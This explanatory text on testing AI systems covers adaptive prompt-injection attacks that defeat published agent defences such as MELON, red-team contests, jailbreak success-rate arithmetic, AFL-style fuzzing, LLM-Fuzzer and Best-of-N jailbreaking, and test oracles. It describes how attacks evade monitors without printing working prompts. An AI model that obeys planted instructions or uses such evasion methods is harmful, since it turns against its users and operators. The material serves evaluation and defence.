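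The result also depends on which models the attacks came from. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected successful attacks from a public contest and tried them on other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Opus 4.5 would have had a perfect score on a test made up only of the Qwen attacks, even though contestants had broken it at least 44 times.

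Fixed lists of attacks also become less useful over time. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, Anthropic says it stopped reporting a 2025 benchmark of attacks on agents because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. It replaced the benchmark with a newer fixed set, on which single attempts against the older Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5 percent of the time. An attacking tool that had learned from earlier attempts succeeded in 7 percent of its attempts on the same model. The two tests used different scenarios, so the gap does not measure the effect of adaptation alone.

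An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the particular defence it targets. MELON, a defence for agents, runs the model a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, the calls must have come from the material the agent read, and MELON raises an alarm. The search by Nasr and colleagues broke MELON in 76 percent of cases on one model without any information about how it worked. Once the attacker had a description of MELON, it learned to write instructions that applied only in the first run, and the rate rose to 95 percent. Because this attack depends on MELON's design, no one could have included it in a list of attacks before MELON existed.

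### Twelve published defences, tested again

Nasr and colleagues retested twelve defences of four types. Some changed the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some added a detector to filter inputs or outputs, and some relied on a secret check, as MELON does. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers ran only the attacks they expected to work best on each defence, and checked the successes by hand in case an attack had only exploited a flaw in the scoring.

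The prompt injection tests mainly used 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent reads messages and documents that contain planted instructions. The search could query the system up to 800 times per task. For two of the four models, the next table gives the percentage of tasks on which the attack succeeded, first with AgentDojo's fixed attack template and then with the adaptive search.

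| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
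| PIGuard (detector) | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| MELON (second run) | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

A tester who used only the fixed template would have concluded that GPT-5 Mini needed no defence. When the search found an attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it usually did so early, after a median of 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence. Defences based on training did no better. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from a reported 2 percent to 96 percent, and Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed on every request in the test.

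The table suggests that some defences help. With GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75 to 47 percent, a larger drop than chance would easily produce on 80 tasks. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget would have broken GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this. Some protection also interfered with ordinary work. With PIGuard switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, down from 74 percent.

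The researchers also deliberately left out a defence called "plan-then-execute". In this design, the agent decides which tools to call before it reads any untrusted text, so an injection could not have worked in most of the chosen tasks. The shop could use this design for simple questions about an order, but it would not suit a request such as "read the reviews and do whatever they recommend", where the right action depends on the text.

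More than 500 people then took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. They attacked ten models and five of the defences in 40 challenges, and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. They beat every challenge. The contestants together succeeded on all 29 scenarios that the search had also attempted, while the search succeeded on 69 percent of them.

This is weaker evidence for human superiority than it looks. Up to several hundred people attempted each scenario separately, while the search ran only once, and its results varied a lot from run to run. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search. The contest does show that a failed automated search is poor evidence of safety, since people succeeded on all nine scenarios where the search had failed.

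### A public contest on agents, and a newer model

The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe was larger. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in the e-mails, web pages and code that agents read. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it. Contestants succeeded 8,648 times across 13 models, most of them from late 2025. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A single template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

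Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, and contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks. This may be partly because they could reuse a successful attack on other models and scenarios.

The threat model favoured the attackers, who saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability in a single turn. That is reasonable given how much the attackers knew, but more skilled or better-funded attackers could still achieve higher success rates, and someone who can continue the conversation has options that the contest excluded.

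Newer models have improved, according to their developers' own figures. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on 40 coding scenarios with an automated attacker that made 200 attempts at each. When the models used extended thinking, the attacker succeeded in 0.56 percent of attempts on Opus 5, compared with 7.03 percent on Opus 4.8. It succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios on Opus 5, compared with 23 on Opus 4.8. An extra safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them reduced the number for Opus 5 to 4.

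The attacker in this test had practised on earlier models, so it may have been better at exploiting Opus 4.8's weaknesses. That probably does not explain all of the improvement, because in a separate test the attacker was optimised directly on the 14 computer-use scenarios being tested, and the number broken still fell from seven to one. The system card lacks a large test with human attackers. The open contest in which outsiders attack the model for rewards was still being prepared for Opus 5.

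### Attack success rate needs a budget

The attack success rate for a single contest can vary widely depending on what is counted. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers an earlier contest, held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, or 3.4 percent. The average rate reported in the paper is 12.7 percent, counted per user session. Counted by behaviour, the rate was 100 percent, because contestants made every model misbehave in every way that the organisers had specified.

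The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 1 percent after one attempt, 63 percent after 100 and 99 percent after 500. Two developers with equally weak systems could therefore truthfully report attack success rates of 1 percent and 99 percent if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed 500.

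Attempts are rarely independent, however. A more general formula covers the other cases:

$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{K} (1 - p_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that attempt $t$ succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. If an attacker sends the same text again to a system with no randomness, $p_t$ is zero after the first failure. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore recommends counting how many different responses a set of attempts produced. For an attacker who learns from failures, $p_t$ rises. It drops to zero when the shop closes the attacker's account.

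$p_t$ also falls when some goals are harder than others, because the goals that remain unbroken after many attempts tend to be the hard ones. Suppose attempts succeed 2 percent of the time on half the goals and never on the other half. The average is still 1 percent, but 100 attempts break only 43 percent of the goals, compared with 63 percent if all goals were equally hard, and no number of attempts breaks more than 50 percent.

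Published figures follow this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security firm that hosted both public contests. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the last two figures would have been 38 and 99 percent. Anthropic's test of Opus 5 shows the same effect. If its 0.56 percent success rate had applied equally to all 40 scenarios, 200 attempts at each would have broken about 27 scenarios, but they broke 13. The successes came from a few weak scenarios, which are the ones to fix.

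If many goals have very low success rates, the share still unbroken after $K$ attempts may fall like $K^{-a}$ for some constant $a$, much more slowly than if every goal had the same success rate. With $a = 0.5$, ten times as many attempts would still leave about a third of the remaining goals unbroken. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes it as well established that averaging over unequal success rates can produce such power laws, but its own measurements did not follow a clean power law. Estimating the result of 10,000 attempts from the first 100 is therefore risky.

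The budget given to each attack can change which one appears stronger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that repeatedly rephrases a request with one that sets it inside a fictional story. With the original settings, rephrasing could use up to 25 responses per request and the story attack only one, and rephrasing came out 32 percentage points ahead. When both could use up to five responses, rephrasing fell 50 points behind. The change also cut the rephrasing attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

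Attacks given the same number of attempts can still use different amounts of computation, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, because some also run other models or compute gradients. *Fair ASR* (2026) adds that many comparisons use the same requests and judges for every attack but keep each attack's original search settings. For human attackers, time may be a better measure of effort. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, states that the institute's red teamers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak (one that gets around a model's safety rules in general) for one generation of models and several hours for a later one. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

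The list of goals also needs checking, because many jailbreak studies count some harmless requests as "harmful", and answering a harmless request is not a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues make this criticism of a study that reported a success rate above 80 percent for political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Success rates in a contest also depend on its rules. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 28.8 percent of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and 43.7 percent with Spotlighting. Spotlighting probably did not make the model that much weaker. Shorter attacks earned more points, so anyone with a working attack had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and each could count as another success.

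### When there is an opponent

People often object that the worst case is unrealistic, because real attackers don't see the conversation in advance and hundreds of attempts could get them noticed. Anthropic makes both points about its own tests and calls their threat model deliberately permissive. A team with little money might reasonably ask why it should prepare for an opponent who has a copy of the conversation and can make 200 attempts without penalty.

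The answer depends on who can write the text that the model reads. Anyone can use a shop's public chat window, including people trying to get free kettles, and they can open new accounts when the shop closes their old ones. If an agent reads web pages, e-mails or reviews, an attacker can write the text once, and each visit by a different user becomes a new attempt.

Finding an attack may also be much harder than using it. In the contest described by Dziemian and colleagues, 0.5 percent of the attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded. But when the researchers reran attacks that had already succeeded on Claude and GPT models, these worked again at least half the time. If a stranger finds a review of this kind that works half the time, and the shop's assistant reads it in 2,000 conversations a day, the attack would succeed 1,000 times a day. The true number would probably be lower because customers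 ask different questions, but the contest's 0.5 percent rate would still be the wrong figure to plan with.

Other parts of the shop have no opponent. For example, a model might summarise the warehouse software's stock counts every night. Outsiders can't write to those records, and an employee who wanted to cause trouble would have easier ways to do it. A worst-case search could still find a strange sequence of numbers that makes the summary nonsense, but that input matters only to the extent that it is likely to turn up by accident. The shop would learn more from checking the summaries from a few hundred ordinary nights.

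Testers can easily misjudge whether a component has an opponent. An order record may contain delivery instructions that a customer typed, even though it looks like internal data, and a product description may come from a supplier. Before ruling out an opponent, the tester should trace each piece of text that reaches the model back to the person who wrote it.

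## Fuzzing: generating inputs in bulk to find unlisted failures

A component with no opponent can still receive an input that nobody expected. The shop's warehouse software might write a stock count as "1.2e3" or cut a product name in half, and no requirement mentions either case. Fuzzing looks for the failures such inputs cause by running a program on far more inputs than a person could write, many of them malformed. Most runs reveal nothing, so fuzzing is worthwhile only if each run takes little time and compute and software can pick out the few that matter.

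### Random characters on UNIX

One rainy night, a member of Barton Miller's group was working from home over a phone line that added stray characters to whatever he typed, and these made several basic UNIX programs crash. Miller, Fredriksen and So then wrote fuzz, a program that produces random characters, to cause such crashes on purpose. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989), they report sending streams of up to 100,000 characters to 88 utilities, including text editors and compilers. On each of the six versions of UNIX that they tested fully, between 24.5 and 33.3 percent of the available utilities crashed or hung. One of the bugs came from a programming habit that the Internet worm of 1988 had also exploited to get into computers.

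A utility passed if it ended normally, whatever it printed. Miller and colleagues called this a coarse notion of correctness and offered the method as a complement to existing tests. The rule doesn't require a description of what a program should do, so the same test works on a text editor and a compiler. According to Miller's fuzzing page at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, this makes classic fuzz testing easy to automate and lets testers compare results across applications, operating systems and vendors.

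But purely random input rarely gets far into a program. Suppose the shop's order files must begin with the four characters "ORD1", and the program that reads them rejects anything else. Four random bytes match about once in $256^4$ (4.3 billion) attempts. At 500 attempts a second, the fuzzer would need about 100 days on average to pass this check. If the program checks one character at a time, a fuzzer that detects when the first character is right can keep it and work on the second. Each character then takes 256 attempts on average, and all four take about two seconds.

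### How AFL uses feedback

AFL, short for American Fuzzy Lop, made this kind of feedback practical for ordinary programs. Zalewski, in *american fuzzy lop*, the manual for the fuzzer he released in 2013, explains that blind random changes are very unlikely to reach some parts of a program. Slightly simplified, AFL works as follows:

1. Load the seeds, which are one or more small files that the program normally accepts, into a queue.
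2. Take the next file from the queue.
3. Cut it down to the smallest size that leaves the program's measured behaviour unchanged.
4. Make many mutated copies, for example by flipping bits, adding small numbers, deleting blocks or joining two files.
5. Run the program on each copy. Add the copy to the queue if it reaches new code, and save it for a person to inspect if the program crashes or hangs.
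6. Return to step 2.

To recognise new code, AFL compiles the program with a few extra instructions at every branch point, which count each transition from one block of code to another. Runs that go through blocks in the order A, B, C, D, E and A, B, D, C, E execute the same blocks, but only the second contains the transitions BD, DC and CE. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, which this community-maintained successor inherited from AFL, argues that security flaws come more often from an unexpected transition than from reaching a new block. AFL also groups the counts into ranges, so going through a loop twice instead of once counts as new, but 48 times instead of 47 does not. All the counts fit into a 64-kilobyte table, which AFL can check in microseconds.

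The same document compares several signals on GNU patch, a program that applies a list of changes to a text file. Each session began with a dummy text file.

| What the fuzzer kept | Transitions reached |
|---|---|
| Nothing (starting file only) | 163 |
| Nothing (long run of blind mutations) | 265 |
| Files that reached a new block | 1,130 |
| Files that reached a new transition | 2,070 |
| Files with a new transition or a new count (AFL) | 2,597 |

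AFL reached almost ten times as many transitions as a blind run of comparable length. In another experiment, the fuzzer started from a valid list of changes and used only simple, sequential mutations. AFL then reached 2,040 transitions and blind fuzzing 1,409, so much of AFL's advantage in the first test may have come from working out the file format. AFL found one crash in the second experiment and the other strategies found none. One crash is too little evidence to compare their ability to find bugs, and both experiments used a single program.

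Reaching new code is only a proxy for finding new behaviour. On the refund function from the first section, AFL would soon cover every transition. An order with −5 days since purchase follows the same path as one with 10 days, so AFL would discard it, even though it exposes the missing rule about purchase dates in the future.

### Three conditions for fuzzing

A fuzzer of this type needs runs that take little compute, because almost all of them find nothing useful. It also needs a signal of novelty that takes little compute to check, so that it can decide which inputs to keep. Its oracle has to work without a specification, since nobody can write an expected result for an input the fuzzer hasn't generated yet.

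AFL's design shows how important speed is in fuzzing. By default, it abandons any run that takes more than about five times as long as usual, because a slightly better path isn't worth a large loss of speed. At 500 runs a second, it completes about 43 million runs a day.

The inputs must also pass the program's first checks. Zalewski warns that AFL makes little progress when a checksum or cryptographic signature protects the data, because nearly every mutated file fails the check and the program rejects it at once. He suggests switching off the check in a special test version. If the shop's payment service signs its messages, the tester can switch off the signature check in the same way and fuzz the code that runs after it, as long as the test version never reaches the live shop.

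### The ordinary code around a model

All three conditions hold for the conventional code in a generative system. To pay a refund, the model in the shop's assistant writes a short structured text with an order number and an amount. A parser turns this text into values and passes them to the refund tool. A fuzzer can start from a valid request for 45 euros and mutate it millions of times without calling the model.

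Suppose the tool checks the limit with the line `if amount > 50: reject`. A mutation that inserts a minus sign produces −45, which passes the check. NaN ("not a number"), a special value that Python's standard parser accepts, also passes, because `NaN > 50` is false. A fuzzer that detects only crashes might miss both. Zalewski recommends adding a line that deliberately stops the program when a result makes no sense, and reports that testers have found quite a few interesting bugs this way. Here, the line could stop the program whenever it is about to pay an amount that is not between 0 and 50 euros. This line specifies only a small part of the tool's correct behavior, but it applies to every input the fuzzer generates.

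Some checks of this type need even less knowledge of the program. One of Zalewski's examples compresses data, decompresses it and stops if the result differs from the original. The same idea works for a tokeniser, which splits text into the tokens a model reads. Turning text into tokens and back should normally give the original text, but a tokeniser that deliberately changes some characters, such as unusual spaces, needs a slightly looser check.

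Another option is differential testing, which runs the same input through two programs that should give the same result and reports any difference. *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (2026), a literature review, describes how TitanFuzz applies it to deep-learning libraries, the software that carries out a model's calculations. TitanFuzz has a language model write and mutate whole test programs. Differential testing would also have suited the third of Anthropic's infrastructure bugs, since a fuzzer could have generated many configurations and batch sizes for comparing the fast operation with an exact calculation. Such a comparison needs a tolerance, because two correct programs can round the last digits of a number differently.

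A language model that writes tests is much slower than the code it tests, so several tools call the model only occasionally. VISTAFUZZ, presented in *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries* (2026), has a model read the documentation of each library function once and extract the rules for valid inputs. Conventional code can then produce any number of tests from those rules without calling the model again. G2Fuzz, another tool in the review, asks a model for new generators of images, audio or PDF files when AFL++ stops making progress, and leaves the ordinary mutations to AFL++.

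### Odd tokens and tool descriptions

Some inputs, such as those containing "glitch" tokens, can make the model itself fail in a way that a simple program can detect. Developers choose a tokeniser's vocabulary by counting which pieces of text are common in a large collection, and may then train the model on a different collection. If the first collection contained thousands of posts from one forum and the second left them out, a frequent poster's user name can be a single token that the model has hardly ever seen. Training has barely adjusted the numbers that represent this token, so a message containing it may get a garbled or unrelated reply.

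A tester can ask the model to repeat each token in its vocabulary and check that the reply matches exactly. This check is the oracle, and it requires no knowledge of what the model is for. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 100,000 short calls, so the tester can try every token and doesn't need a signal of novelty to guide the search. But there are 10 billion pairs of tokens, which is too many to try. The fuzzer would need some way to tell which pairs are promising, and a correct repetition doesn't indicate that a similar pair would fail. The test also shows little about what a glitch token would do in a real conversation, where the model has to do more than repeat it.

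Fuzzing also partly works for tool descriptions. A model decides how to call a tool by reading its description, which may leave out something the code requires. For example, the description of the shop's order lookup might list the input as "the order number" when the code accepts only eight digits. If a customer writes "order 4512", the model passes on 4512 and the lookup returns an error, even though the model followed the description.

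ToolFuzz, published in 2025, looks for such mismatches. It combines fuzzing with queries written by a language model, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). *PALADIN* (2025), a paper on agents that recover from tool failures, reports that ToolFuzz found over 20 times as many specification-related failures as methods based on prompting alone. The test covered 35 custom tools and 32 from LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. One badly worded description can cause many failures, so the ratio doesn't show how many tools needed repair.

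An error from the shop's lookup is almost as easy to detect as a crash, but a wrong result is harder to catch. If the lookup silently fills in the missing digits and returns another customer's order, a fuzzer that checks only for errors will record the run as a success. Tests that pass through a model also cost more than direct calls to the code. A tester can reduce the cost by having the model write a few hundred varied customer requests, then mutating the resulting tool calls without calling the model again.

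### The meaning of a reply

The conditions for fuzzing are largely unmet when the tester wants to know whether the assistant's answers are right. If one reply takes two seconds, a single connection completes 43,200 runs a day, a thousandth of what the fuzzer AFL completes at 500 runs a second. The tester can match that rate by opening a thousand connections, but still has to pay for every reply.

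Code coverage also stops being a useful signal of novelty. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, performs much the same calculations whether a customer asks about kettles or threatens to sue, so a few messages will execute nearly all the code that ordinary messages can reach. The text of the reply is no better as a signal, because the assistant words its answers differently each time and the fuzzer would keep almost every input. Signals from inside the model, such as neuron coverage, are another option, but customers of a commercial model rarely have the access needed to measure them.

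The assistant's tool calls are more promising. A fuzzer could record the sequence of calls and treat each new pair of consecutive calls as AFL treats a new transition. If the assistant had always looked up the customer's order before paying a refund, the first conversation in which it paid before looking anything up would go into the queue. This signal takes almost no computation to collect, but it can't reveal wrong advice in a conversation where the assistant calls no tools.

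The oracle is the largest obstacle, because a wrong answer produces no error message. A rule meant to catch invented return periods could flag any reply that contains a number of days other than 30, but it would also flag the correct reply "You bought this 60 days ago, so you can't return it". It would miss the incorrect reply "You have two months".

Mutations cause trouble for a similar reason. When AFL flips one bit in an image file, the copy usually still runs most of the same code, so any progress carries over. But small random changes to a sentence tend to produce either spelling mistakes, which don't affect a good model's answer, or a different question with a different correct answer.

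### LLM-Fuzzer: a fuzzing loop with an attacker's goal

*LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), first released as GPTFuzzer, applies AFL's loop to the text that a model produces. It starts with 77 jailbreak templates written by people, each a reusable text with a gap for a question that the model should refuse to answer. In each round, the fuzzer picks a template, has GPT-3.5 rewrite it or blend it with another, inserts a question and sends the result to the target model. A smaller model then classifies the reply as harmful or harmless. If the reply is harmful, the fuzzer adds the new template to the pool.

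Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their program does not use code coverage or crashes for guidance, but say it follows the other steps of fuzzing. The table compares the two programs part by part.

| Part | AFL | LLM-Fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | small files that the program accepts | jailbreak templates written by people |
| Choice of seed | favours small, fast files that together cover all known transitions | favours templates that have succeeded or that it has rarely tried |
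| Mutation | changes to bits, numbers and blocks | rewriting by a language model |
| Input joins the queue if | it reaches new code | it produces a harmful reply |
| Failure | crash or hang | harmful reply, according to a classifier |

The rule for choosing a template comes from Monte Carlo tree search, a method for exploring a large tree of choices. Each original template is the start of a branch, and its successful descendants hang from it. The fuzzer follows the branches with the highest score:

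$$\frac{r}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n}},$$

where $r$ is the total reward a template has earned, $n$ is the number of visits to it and $N$ is the number of visits to its parent. Suppose the parent has had 100 visits. A template with a reward of 6 from ten visits scores 1.56, while one with no reward from two visits scores 2.15, so the fuzzer goes to the second. Yu and colleagues added a chance of stopping early at a template partway down the tree, and cut the reward for templates deep in it, so that the search wouldn't stay with one successful family.

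These results are for older models that developers have since replaced several times. The first experiment used 100 questions that neither target model would answer with any of the 77 original templates. With up to 500 queries per question, LLM-Fuzzer found a working template for about 97 questions on GPT-3.5 and 90 on the smallest Llama 2 chat model, after averages of 225 and 345 queries. In the second experiment, the fuzzer tested each new template on all 100 questions and used 50,000 queries in total. The best single template worked on 89 percent of the questions with GPT-3.5 and 58 percent with Llama 2.

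The searches were cheap as attacks, but running them at the scale of conventional fuzzing would be expensive. Finding a working template for GPT-3.5 cost about $0.048, or roughly $0.0002 per query. At that price, the 43 million runs AFL makes in a day would cost about $9,200.

Classifier errors also make the results less certain. The classifier agreed with human labels on 96 percent of the replies held out for testing. In the first experiment, the search on each question stopped at the first reported success, so a single mistake could end it. If the classifier wrongly flagged one refusal in 1,000, a model that never failed would still appear to fail on 39 percent of the questions within 500 attempts. Occasional mistakes can't explain a template that works on 89 percent of questions, but a search that selects templates using the classifier's verdicts may find ones that the classifier consistently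 misjudges.

This can be called fuzzing because it works in a loop, mutating a pool of seeds in bulk and using a rule to keep the search varied. The name also fits current usage. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) includes output that breaks a model's policy, along with crashes and logic errors, in the unexpected behaviour that fuzzing tries to trigger.

The most important difference between AFL and LLM-Fuzzer is which inputs they keep. AFL saves a harmless file if it reached new code, and a later mutation of that file may crash the program. Because AFL tracks new code separately from crashes, it can make progress long before it finds a bug. LLM-Fuzzer keeps a new template only if it succeeds. If the search for each question in the first experiment began again with the original 77 templates, it had no success to build on until it stopped. In that case, it would have been sampling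 rewritten versions of the originals, with a rule that spread the attempts among them.

The second experiment gave the search more informative feedback, because a template that worked on 18 of 100 questions scored higher than one that worked on two. This feedback clearly helped. With Llama 2 as the target, the best template worked on 58 percent of the questions when the fuzzer used its own selection rule, but on only 34 percent when it picked templates at random.

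LLM-Fuzzer also starts from a list of forbidden questions. It finds new ways to reach failures that someone has already named, while AFL can find a bug in code that nobody suspected. For these reasons, LLM-Fuzzer is better described as an adversarial search that uses a fuzzer's methods. If it finds nothing, the shop learns only that one attack method failed within one budget, and still doesn't know whether the assistant misquotes the return period.

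Later tools have mostly tried to make the search more efficient. In *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, for example, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) use a second model to estimate which parts of a prompt trigger a refusal, then concentrate the mutations there. They report a 90 percent success rate with over 70 percent fewer queries than earlier methods.

### Best-of-N: random variation without feedback

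*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), by Hughes and colleagues, describes an attack that uses no feedback from refusals. The attacker makes random changes to the surface of a request and sends it up to $N$ times, until the model complies. This requires no access to the model's internals. The method is closer to Miller's random characters than to AFL, but unlike Miller, who was looking for any crash, the attacker wants an answer to a specific question.

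Success grew steadily with the number of samples. Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fitted the attack success rate (ASR) well across many models and across several kinds of input:

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = a N^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model. Suppose 100 samples succeed on 20 percent of requests and $b$ is 0.3. Multiplying $N$ by ten then roughly halves the left-hand side, which is the same as taking the square root of the success rate. The rate rises to about 45 percent with 1,000 samples and 67 percent with 10,000. When success is already close to 100 percent, the left-hand side is almost equal to the share of requests still unbroken, so that share also falls as a power of $N$.

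Hughes and colleagues used the formula to forecast the result of an attack from a tenth of the samples. For some models, including GPT-4o, attack success rose slightly faster than the fitted line. They also noted that a classifier with fewer false alarms would allow a better test of the formula, since false alarms accumulate as $N$ grows.

Other researchers have since reported that the power law gives way to exponential growth when $N$ is large enough. *Escaping Alignment*, which disputes that the law was ever clean, suggests that the change comes from the limited number of requests in the test. Once an attack has broken all but the hardest of 100 requests, only its success probability $p$ on that request matters, and the chance that the request remains unbroken shrinks exponentially, as $(1-p)^N$. A longer list would probably contain harder requests and delay the change. Anyone who extrapolates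 from a short list may therefore conclude that an attack will soon break everything, when the list just doesn't include harder requests.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* points out that differences can come only from random changes to the text or from randomness in the model or its defences. In that paper's main tests, 97 to 100 percent of the responses to a typical request were distinct.

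*Depth, Not Breadth* also shows how to get results for many budgets from one set of stored attempts. Suppose a tester has saved $M$ attempts at a request, of which $k$ succeeded. If the attempts had come in random order, the first success would have arrived on average at attempt number

$$\frac{M+1}{k+1}.$$

If 100 stored attempts include four successes and are put in random order, the first success comes at about the 20th attempt on average. A random sample of ten attempts includes at least one success 35 percent of the time. The shop can use the same arithmetic on ordinary failures. For example, if a wrong answer appeared in four of 100 runs of a question, the shop can work out how often ten runs would have caught it.

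### Does fuzzing work on language models?

In *Does Fuzzing LLMs Actually Work?*, a post for the testing company promptfoo, Sauter writes that fuzzing applications built on language models is "rarely successful". Yu and colleagues, however, report success on nearly every question they tried. Both can be right because they use "fuzzing" to mean different methods.

Sauter takes fuzzing from web security, where testers push a fixed list of malformed inputs into every form and address field of a site. This works well against databases, since the same few tricks succeed on many sites. She argues that a language model accepts anything a person can write and that each application has its own instructions, so a list of 10,000 prepared attacks may fail completely. For example, a chatbot that helps people find hotels and rejects every message that isn't about a trip would block a crude request to ignore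 all instructions, but might let through an attack inside a request for a hotel in Miami. She recommends generating attacks tailored to each application's design.

Yu and colleagues mean guided mutation, and they agree that fixed lists go out of date. They show an older version of GPT-3.5 giving in to a template that an upgraded version resists. The retests of published defences by Nasr and colleagues point the same way, since a fixed attack template succeeded far less often than a search. (Some researchers use "fuzzing" for something else again, adding random noise to a model's internal values to see how its behaviour changes, which alters the model instead of its input.)

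Sauter's advice is also close to normal practice among AFL users. Zalewski tells them to start with a good example of the data the program normally expects. A fuzzer that sends bomb-making questions to a hotel chatbot has the same problem as one that sends random bytes to a program with a checksum, because the first check rejects nearly everything and the code behind it goes untested. Promptfoo has a commercial reason to recommend tailored attacks, since its product generates them, and the post gives no measurements, but the argument is sound for the fixed lists it describes.

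Yu and colleagues attacked models directly, without a shop's instructions, filters or tools around them, so their results leave open how well guided mutation works on a complete application. For the shop's assistant, the seeds should be ordinary customer messages about orders and returns. The fuzzer could then look for conversations in which the model requests a refund of more than 50 euros, which one line of code can detect. To find conversations in which the assistant misstates the return policy, the fuzzer would need an oracle that can interpret the meaning of the assistant's replies.

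## How each approach decides that an output is a failure

A tester can send the shop's assistant thousands of messages overnight, but a person or a program then has to decide which replies are wrong. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour. They note that researchers had worked for nearly four decades on generating test inputs but paid much less attention to checking the results automatically.

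Barr and colleagues measure an oracle against an imaginary one that always gives the right verdict. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, which means it misses no failures. It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, which means it raises no false alarms. For the shop's assistant, a crash check is complete, because no correct reply crashes the server, but it is not sound, because it also accepts a reply that invents a 60-day return period.

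### Seven oracles and the specification they need

The next table ranks the common oracles roughly by how much someone has to specify before using them.

| Oracle | What someone must supply | It reports a failure when |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or error | nothing | the server stops responding |
| Coded rule | one property that must always hold | a payment exceeds 50 euros |
| Agreement between systems | a second system for the same task | two models request different refunds for one order |
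| Relation between two outputs | how a change of input should affect the output | a reworded question gets a different refund decision |
| Expected answer | the right result for each input | an opened 40-euro kettle on day 10 doesn't earn 32 euros |
| Judge model | written criteria that cover any reply | a second model finds that the reply contradicts the policy |
| Person | the policy, and a sense of what it leaves out | a manager finds the reply misleading |

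Parts of the order are debatable. For example, using a second system requires no written rule, but that system already contains somebody's interpretation of the whole policy.

Conventional quality assurance mainly compares outputs with expected answers, and adds coded rules where several answers would be acceptable. Fuzzers normally look for crashes, but they can also apply coded rules or compare outputs with those of a second system. In adversarial testing, an output is a failure if it achieves the opponent's goal. If the goal is an action, such as a payment, a coded rule can detect it. If the goal is harmful text, testers usually need people or a judge model, such as the classifier that LLM-Fuzzer uses.

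### Metamorphic relations: comparing two answers

A tester can detect a failure without knowing the right answer by comparing the outputs for two inputs that should get the same answer. Suppose a customer writes, "I bought a kettle 12 days ago and haven't opened it. Can I return it?" The tester rewords this as "Can I return an unopened kettle that I bought 12 days ago?" If the assistant approves one return and rejects the other, at least one decision is wrong.

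A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication. For a system $f$ and two inputs,

$$R_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow R_o\bigl(f(x_1), f(x_2)\bigr).$$

Here $R_i$ means that $x_2$ is a rewording of $x_1$, and $R_o$ means that the refund decisions match. CheckList's invariance and directional tests are also metamorphic relations. Another relation for the shop is that returning an item later never earns a larger refund than returning it earlier. Checking this doesn't require the tester to know the 30-day limit, but it also can't reveal that the assistant applies a 60-day limit instead.

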